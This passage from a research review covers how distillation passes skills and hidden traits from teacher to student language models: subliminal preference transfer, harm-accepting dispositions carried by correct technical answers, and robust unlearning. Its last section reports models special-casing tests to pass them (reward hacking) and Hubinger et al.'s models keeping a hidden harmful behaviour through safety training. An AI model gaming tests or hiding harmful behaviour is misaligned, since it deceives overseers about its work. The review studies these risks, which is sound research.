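|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | 9.6% | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| OlymMATH, easier problems in English | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.6% |
| The same in Chinese | 11.2% | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| OlymMATH, harder problems | 3.2% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Chains of two AIME 2024 problems | 6.0% | 12.3% | 16.3% |

(The paper prints the same five figures for this teacher and for a student that it taught with mathematics prompts, so the last column may contain a copying error.)

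A teacher's weaknesses also spread to the student, whatever the subject of the prompts. JustRL-1.5B is worse at science than its untrained sibling, and it lowered the student's science score whether the prompts were about science or mathematics. A developer who uses several teachers therefore cannot limit each one's influence to its own subject by choosing which prompts it gets. In one experiment, Light-R1-14B taught a 7-billion-parameter student mathematics while Polaris-7B taught it science and instruction following. Giving Light-R1-14B a larger share of the prompts made the student worse at mathematics, because most of the student's improvement in mathematics came from Polaris-7B, the teacher that shared its origin.

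The pairs in the main comparisons differed in relative size as well as origin, since the cross-origin teachers were larger than their students and the same-origin teachers were the same size. But the cross-origin students had learned from much the same text as their teachers, because Light-R1-14B and Polaris-7B both descend from models trained on R1's traces. Li and colleagues also measured how many of the 16 most probable next tokens the teacher and student shared. For same-origin pairs, the overlap started higher and rose during training, while for cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell. Cross-origin training reduced the disagreement on the training prompts without making the two models more alike in general.

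### New skills, or better use of old ones

A same-origin teacher is the student plus some further training, so the two already share most of their skills. Venhoff and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. If so, JustRL-1.5B is better than its sibling mainly because it plans, checks or changes its approach at better moments. On-policy distillation would then get the student to use skills it already had, some of them from R1's traces. This would explain why the choice of problems matters so little, since almost any problem gives the student chances to plan and check. It would also explain the wide reach of same-origin teachers, because a larger cross-origin teacher may owe more of its advantage to skills the student lacks.

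Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, provide some evidence for this reading. They taught R1 students of two sizes with either a sibling that had gone through reinforcement learning or a larger R1 student. The larger teachers scored higher on benchmarks but passed on little, while the siblings improved the students substantially. The researchers then looked at the 1% of positions where each teacher called for the biggest change in the student's probabilities. The table gives the frequency of each kind of text at these positions, relative to its frequency in the responses as a whole:

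| Kind of text | 1.5 billion, sibling | 1.5 billion, larger teacher | 7 billion, sibling | 7 billion, larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words of a plan | 3.59 | 0.30 | 4.13 | 1.06 |
| Change of approach | 1.63 | 0.70 | 2.61 | 0.65 |
| Start of a check | 1.37 | 1.20 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| "Wait" and its variants | 1.74 | 0.43 | 4.50 | 1.23 |
| Tokens containing digits | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

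The siblings' strongest corrections tended to be about how the student managed its reasoning, and were seldom about its arithmetic. The sample had only eleven responses for each size of student, and a language model labeled the plans, checks and changes of approach.

The researchers also measured how well the corrections at different positions add up. If gᵢ is the change to the parameters that position i calls for, its coherence is

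C = ‖average of gᵢ‖² / average of ‖gᵢ‖²

Coherence is 1 when two equal changes are in the same direction and 0 when they are in opposite directions. For the 7-billion-parameter student, coherence was about three times as high with the sibling as with the larger teacher, whose corrections cancelled one another more. The difference was smaller for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

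The result for Light-R1-7B seems to count against the idea of reawakened skills. This same-origin teacher learned by copying traces, which can add skills, and it too brought its student close to its own level. But Li and colleagues remark that in large-scale training such teachers often fail to pass on everything they can do. Settling the question would require letting the student attempt each problem hundreds of times before distillation, then checking whether it afterwards solves any problem it had never solved before.

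### Improvements that do not reach the student

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller version of that test. They took Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning and used the improved model to teach smaller Qwen3 models, which makes these cross-origin pairs. They call the difference between the two models' improvements the transfer gap:

G = (teacher's gain from reinforcement learning) − (student's gain from distillation)

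Extra training raised the teacher's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 15% to 41%, a gain of 26 points. A student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 7.9 points, leaving a gap of 18.1 between its gain and the teacher's. A student with 1.7 billion parameters gained 13.4 points, leaving a gap of 12.5. These gaps don't measure exactly how much of the teacher's new ability was lost, because a student's gain can include things the teacher knew before the extra training.

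The researchers distinguish two kinds of problems. In the first, the teacher sometimes succeeded but the student never did in its sampled attempts. In the second, the student succeeded, but less often than the teacher. The first kind made up 7% of the training problems for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and the second made up 36%, so this teacher could mostly help the student become more reliable on problems it already sometimes solved. With forward KL, students of three sizes solved between 46% and 62% of the test problems that they had never solved before, compared with 40% to 59% with reverse KL. Reverse KL did less damage to students' performance on problems they already sometimes solved. Both results fit the strengths of the two pushes calculated earlier.

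Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two, using forward KL for problems of the first kind and reverse KL for the second, and concentrating on the positions where a correction seemed most useful. For comparison, they also trained the students by reinforcement learning without any teacher. The average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was:

| Training | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
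|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 26.0% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 27.0% | 39.0% | 52.3% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 26.6% | 39.3% | 52.8% |
| Combined method | 28.9% | 40.5% | 54.3% |

Students trained without a teacher did almost as well as students trained with one, though most of these figures come from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance. Even on problems the students had never solved before, the combined method succeeded only 0.4 to 7.9 points more often than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a student writes by itself, so most of these problems were probably already within the student's reach. This is the best evidence that much of the apparent transfer is students making better use of skills they already had, though the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter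 students seem to have learned something more from the teacher.

A student can also gain about as much as its teacher without improving on all the same problems. For the largest student, the combined method shrank the transfer gap to half a point. Yet the student did not improve on a third of the 567 test problems that the teacher solved more often after its reinforcement learning, so it must have made up the difference on other problems.

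### Learning when to check

If distillation teaches a student when to use its skills, it should change where the student checks its work as well as how often. Hong and colleagues tested this at the beginnings of sentences. Their measure of mismatch is the forward KL divergence with only two outcomes: the sentence starts with "wait" or it does not. The mismatch is 0.27, for example, when the teacher's probability of "wait" is 15% and the student's is 50%. The researchers kept the text fixed and separated the places where the student was initially too ready to write "wait" from those where it was too reluctant. They did this for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student and for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size that had first copied some of the teacher's solutions. JustRL-1.5B taught both:

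| Student and its initial tendency | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, too ready to check | 0.079 | 0.003 |
| R1 student, too reluctant | 0.192 | 0.015 |
| Qwen student, too ready to check | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Qwen student, too reluctant | 0.563 | 0.381 |

The R1 student learned to start fewer checks in some places and more in others. If it had only become less likely to write "wait", its mismatch with the teacher would have grown in the places where it learned to start more. The students trained on R1's fixed traces seemed to lack this kind of adjustment, since they wrote about as much as R1 overall but not on the same problems. The R1 student also moved closer to the teacher on text written by the Qwen model, though it followed the teacher's pattern less exactly there.

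The Qwen student improved only where it had started checks too rarely. At places in its own text where the teacher would start a check about 15% of the time, the student's probability of starting one rose from 33% to 50%, further above the teacher's rate. It had apparently learned to check more often, but had only partly learned when to check.

A student may also start a check in the right place without finding the mistake. Much of the 7-billion-parameter R1 student's hesitation turned out to be unnecessary, and a well-placed "wait" could be unnecessary too. An experimenter could test this by inserting a wrong digit just before the "wait" and seeing whether the student corrects it.

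### Continuing without being able to finish

The Qwen student's preparation was necessary. When the same model trained without it, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the loss fell from 0.58 to 0.07, but accuracy on competition mathematics declined substantially within 100 steps.

The teacher was used to reasoning at length, so its scores discouraged the student from answering early. Hong and colleagues collected 86 points at which the untrained student had been about to give its answer. At each of these, they measured how likely a model was to answer, and then forced it either to answer or to continue reasoning:

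| Model | Chance that it answers now | Correct when forced to answer | Correct when forced to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 74% | 30% | 22% |
| Student after 20 steps | 19% | 30% | 29% |
| Student after 100 steps | 7% | 34% | 3% |
| Teacher | 30% | 42% | 58% |

Continuing helps the teacher reach a better answer. The student learned to continue even more readily than the teacher, but it did not gain the ability that makes continuing worthwhile. After 100 steps, it almost always continued, with a 3% chance of being right, when stopping would have given it a 34% chance.

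Training on the student's own attempts made this worse. The student's long responses became incoherent, and the teacher's predictions gave little useful guidance on how to continue them. Between the 1,536th and 2,047th tokens, the probability of the teacher's most likely next token fell from 94% early in training to 29% about 25 steps later. The student then learned to match these uncertain predictions, which reduced the loss without improving its reasoning. The linear bound does not apply here, because it assumes that the teacher can predict a good next token in whatever state the student reaches.

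Training the student to copy fixed solutions before on-policy distillation solved the problem. After one to four passes through a collection of the teacher's solutions, the student scored between 45.7% and 47.1%. After 100 steps of on-policy distillation, the student that had made one pass scored 45.9%, and the one that had made four scored 56.2%. The fixed solutions had apparently taught the second student to keep a long solution on track, a skill that did not show in its earlier score. Each result comes from a single training run, but the researchers found similar benefits with a larger Qwen model and a Llama model.

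### Teachers that have seen the solution

A developer without a stronger model can use the arrangement described earlier, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has read a worked solution. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, tested whether information that helps the teacher solve problems also makes it a better teacher. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 725 competition problems with three kinds of help, counted the problems that it solved at least once in eight attempts, and then tested its students on AIME 2025:

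| What the teacher had read | Problems the teacher solved | Student's score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 76.4% | 66% (baseline) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

All three kinds of help made the teacher far better at solving problems but left the student below the baseline. The losses amount to between one and three of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, so the smallest may be due to chance. But Adhinarta and colleagues also found that a thinking teacher produced better students when it wasn't given the solution.

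Some of the students' responses referred to "the given solution" when the students hadn't been given one. The problem seems to be that the teacher could consult a solution to help it reach the answer, and the students learned to write as if they were doing the same.

To see how often such shortcuts enter the training signal, Du and colleagues measured the gap between the teacher's and student's log probabilities for each token the student wrote. Only 3% of the tokens had a gap of 1 or more, but they accounted for 52% of the total disagreement. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the teacher private notes that broke the solution into linked steps and had it continue from tokens with a gap of at least 2. Within 16 tokens, 64 continuations contained signs of a correction, such as "an error", while 507 mentioned the private notes. This count may miss corrections that the teacher expressed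 in other ways, but it shows that a large disagreement often reflects what the teacher has read rather than a mistake by the student.

Their remedy is to tell the teacher less. It sees only the steps that the student has already established and those that follow directly from them. Where the two models disagree strongly, the student also rates how surprising it finds the teacher's short continuation. If L is the average surprise per token, the correction receives the weight

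w = (L/β) · exp(1 − L/β)

where β is the level of surprise that the developer considers ideal. With β = 1, a continuation with L = 1 has full weight, while one with L = 0.1, which the student could have written itself, has a weight of 0.25. At L = 4 the weight is 0.20, and 91% of the continuations that were at least this surprising turned out to depend on the private notes. On four mathematics competitions, students trained in this way solved 72.5% of the problems within eight attempts, 6.7 points more than students whose teacher had simply read a reference solution.

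## Preferences that reach the student without the reasons for them

A student can pick up a teacher's preferences without the reasons for them, even from training data that never mention the subject. Similarly, the student models of Du and colleagues learned to mention a solution they had never seen.

### A liking for owls, taught with numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model (the teacher) in its prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They threw out every response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model (the student) on the rest, without the owl prompt. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before, an effect they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) add in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the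 effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning traces, and that it occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 number lists for each animal. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. A dolphin-loving teacher had no effect.

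The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, and the result depended heavily on the size of the LoRA matrices. With very small ones, the student mentioned wolves in only 1% of its answers, and when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the prompt. The student had trained with a standard opening line that introduces it as Qwen, and without this line it mentioned wolves in about 13% of its answers. For cats and eagles, most of the effect returned when the researchers applied the learned changes only at the word "Qwen". The student had linked its own name directly to an animal, without learning any reason to prefer it.

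Ordinary sentences can carry a preference, as numbers can. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teachers paraphrased text that had nothing to do with animals. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and 3.6 for owls, though the owl result could be due to chance. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that choose between images. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas raised how often the student chose pandas from 30.5% to 40.4%, but the gain shrank to 1.6 points when the teacher picked its numbers with some randomness.

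### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about such transfer. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher slightly. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters also move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the inputs are.

The reason is short enough to give here for a squared-error loss. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters and J a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

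Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is a squared length and can't be negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0. Its output on number lists is u + v, and its liking for owls is u. Training the teacher to like owls raises its u to 1, which also raises its output on number lists to 1. A student trained only to match this output raises u and v equally, to 0.5 each, and so gains half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were a different model whose output on number lists was v − u, matching the same teacher would lower u to −0.5, and the student would like owls less than when it started.

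The theorem covers only a small step from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee the direction of later steps, especially once the teacher has moved far away. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured what happens over a whole training run. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits with the first ten. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of noise. It then recognized 55.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

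At each step, they compared the student's update with the one that would most improve its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they overlapped slightly in the helpful direction at 78% of the steps. Kitkana and Arora then removed the overlap whenever it was positive:

g′ = g − (g · d / ‖d‖²) · d

where g is the gradient for matching the extra outputs and d the gradient for recognizing digits. The student still learned to match the extra outputs equally well, but it recognized only 10.1% of the digits. Many tiny overlaps had added up to a skill that the training data never showed. The same-origin teachers that passed on reasoning skill so well in on-policy distillation also shared a starting point with their students, though nobody has shown that this theorem explains their success.

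In language models, Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a single direction in the internal activity. They define it as

v = average over x of [ h(animal prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

where h is the model's activity while it reads a request x. As the student trained on the numbers, its own activity shifted in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. The method also predicted failures: for four of 16 animals, adding the direction to the original model did not make it favour the animal, and students did not learn to favour these animals either. Directions from another model, OLMo-3, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, which would explain why the transfer rarely works between different models.

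The preference a teacher displays imperfectly predicts what its students will learn. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) instilled preferences in teachers by training them on documents that stated those preferences. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased, but much less of the bias reached the student.

### Correct answers from teachers with different priorities

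Developers rarely distil lists of numbers, and the student often comes from another model family. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested transfer under more realistic conditions. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios that each end in a decision. They trained one copy to accept a risk of harming people to get a job done, and the other to avoid that risk. Both copies then answered science and engineering questions with step-by-step working. Tang and Yen kept only correct responses to questions that every version of the teacher could answer, so both training sets covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests.

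The test was ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of some operation and has it choose between an action that advances its objective but may hurt people and a safer, more costly one. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer action in 56.3% of cases and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. Two of their students did so at these rates:

| Student | Tokens left out of training | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
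|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random tokens | 58.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens on which the teachers differ | 51.3% | 31.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random tokens | 53.6% | 27.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Tokens on which the teachers differ | 46.3% | 36.8% |

The teachers differed by 31 points, and the two pairs of students, trained only on their teachers' correct answers to technical questions, differed by 28 and 23 points. On new science questions, the students in each pair scored within two points of each other.

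Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens where the other teacher would have written a different token. Many were ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". Leaving these tokens out of training closed 29% of the gap for the Qwen student and 59% for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random tokens closed almost none of it. The effect remained when another model paraphrased the responses. In on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores the student's text, the gap was still 7 points for the Qwen student and 9 for Granite.

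Later safety training helped but did not erase the difference. Tang and Yen trained the students to prefer safer responses. Harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% in the Qwen student with the harm-accepting teacher, but a student of the unmodified Qwen3-32B reached 52.1% after the same training.

A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had weaker effects, and their Granite students hardly differed. The choice of teacher also didn't consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests.

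It is also unclear whether the students learned an attitude to harm or a general willingness to act. A student that had only become more willing to act would change both in the scenarios about people and in ManagerBench's control scenarios, where only property is at risk. In the control scenarios, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher took the practical action 95.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the student of the unmodified teacher. This 6-point difference is smaller than the 15-point difference in the scenarios about people, but rates this high left little room for a larger one.

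Solutions to mathematics problems can also carry an unrelated preference. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had teachers with a favourite animal write solutions to the school problems in GSM8K, and removed any that mentioned the animal. They trained students on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of these solutions, and trained control students on solutions from a teacher without a favourite. The students ranked their teacher's animal about two places higher than the controls did. Their accuracy on new mathematics problems was always within one point of the controls', so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the preference. Accuracy stayed below 20%, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly such a preference would transfer to a student that had learned mathematics well.

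Dong and colleagues found that students trained on more of a teacher's number lists picked up its preference more exactly. With few lists, the student of a teacher that loves tigers might favour lions instead. With 1,000 lists, students' preference for the teacher's animal rose more than their preference for any other in only 2 of 16 cases, but with 40,000 it did so in 14. When the prompt told the teacher to be evil, students trained on 40,000 of its number lists gave unsafe answers to 33.7% of open questions, against 2.0% for the controls. A small pilot dataset could therefore pass a safety check that the full dataset would fail.

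Their results also qualify the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. Larger LoRA matrices weakened the effect for number lists, but when the data were ordinary responses to instructions, preferences transferred even when all the parameters were trained. A preference can show in many more ways in natural text than in a list of numbers.

Political and religious leanings can spread in the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained teachers to answer survey questions like one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. To measure a model's leaning, they counted the questions on which it gave the first group's majority answer, n₁, and the second group's, n₂, and calculated

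agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither group. The teachers then answered 5,000 commonsense, exam or mathematics questions, and students from three model families were trained on the answers. In every combination, the student whose teacher leaned towards the first group scored higher than the one whose teacher leaned towards the second, even on survey questions that the teachers had not trained on. Mathematics answers contain no argument for either side, so a student trained on them can only have acquired the leaning without the reasons for it.

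### Abilities that stay behind

A student does not take on everything its teacher has. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) studies abilities that a teacher keeps but no longer shows. Developers sometimes train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, but a little further training usually brings the knowledge back.

Lee and colleagues first trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then taught two students to match the English-only model's outputs. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random parameters. Both ended up matching the teacher almost perfectly. But when they trained both students on Korean text, the copy of the bilingual model quickly regained its Korean, while the student that started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the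 English-only model did. So two students with nearly the same outputs can differ greatly in what they can do after a little more training.

Next they suppressed Korean in the bilingual model and used that model to teach a fresh student. The student learned the teacher's English, but it was much slower to learn Korean than the teacher was to relearn it. The same happened when they suppressed multiplication and division in models that kept addition and subtraction, though one of the three suppression methods worked less well there.

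Since training a fresh student takes a lot of computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β its scale and α the extent of the damage. The larger α is, the more training the repair takes and the more slowly the student relearns what the teacher suppressed. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model that had never seen the unwanted data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. On a larger model with knowledge relevant to weapons, it also slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by about 5%.

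Unlike the students of the wolf-loving teacher, these students did not acquire what their teacher concealed. The students' starting points explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized student shared no parameters with its teacher, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that matching outputs would give it the teacher's hidden abilities. Tang and Yen's students came from other model families, so they didn't share parameters with their teacher either, but they had already learned from human writing which words go with caution or boldness. A slight change of wording could strengthen those associations, which a random network lacks.

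The data also differed. The fresh student was trained on the teacher's failures at Korean and learned to fail in the same way, whereas no example in the *Imprinting* data touched on harm, so nothing in the data opposed a change in that direction. Finally, Lee and colleagues measured an ability that requires a lot of learned detail, while the other researchers measured choices between a few options, which a slight shift in probabilities can change. Testing a fresh student on ManagerBench, once it could read well enough, would help to show which of these differences matters most.

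### Behaviour that outlives its reason

In the experiments on preferences, the training data contained neither the preference nor any reason for it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 blog post, describes training data that contained some of the reasons for cheating but no cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, which meant writing code that treated that test's input as a special case. They prompted the model to pass the tests anyway or get no reward, and it cheated 28% of the time.

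The researchers kept 146 honest solutions and trained the same model on only these, without this prompt. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the prompt in place during training, cheating decreased.

The reasoning traces may explain this. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. One trace discussed working around the wrong test before the model wrote correct code. A student that learns to reason about passing the tests, without the teacher's prompt, may act on that reasoning more often than the teacher did in the selected solutions.

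To find out whether this was only subliminal learning, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the prompt left in, so the readable content of the traces probably matters. Readers of the post suggested testing this by training on the code without the traces. The researchers agreed but had not done it. One reader also noted that training favours whatever computation most easily produces the text, which may not be the one the teacher used. The student may therefore have learned to write about tests without weighing them as the teacher did.

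In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported on models that had learned a hidden harmful behaviour together with explicit written reasoning for it. The models kept the behaviour through safety training, even after the researchers had distilled the reasoning away.

An agent that still fetches the key when the door is open is pursuing a means for its own sake. The animal preferences can't show this, because they were never a means to anything. The teacher liked owls only because its prompt told it to. The blog post and *Imprinting* come closer to showing it, because cheating on a test is a means to a reward and accepting a risk to people is a means to finishing a job. The work of Hubinger and colleagues also comes closer, although a model that no longer writes down its reasons may still compute them internally.

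None of these studies removed the original goal. The student coder was no longer told that it would be rewarded for passing the tests, but the tests were still in its prompt, and it may have cheated to pass them. The property scenarios in ManagerBench change what is at risk but keep the objective. Leela's preference for safe moves is better evidence that a preference for a means can persist when it doesn't serve the goal, since it sometimes led the network to miss a win, but winning was still the goal. An experimenter could tell the coder that nobody will run the tests, or give Tang and Yen's students a scenario in which the risky action no longer advances their objective. If a student still cheated or took the risk, and could report that there was nothing to gain, it would be behaving like the rat that keeps pressing the lever for food it no longer wants.
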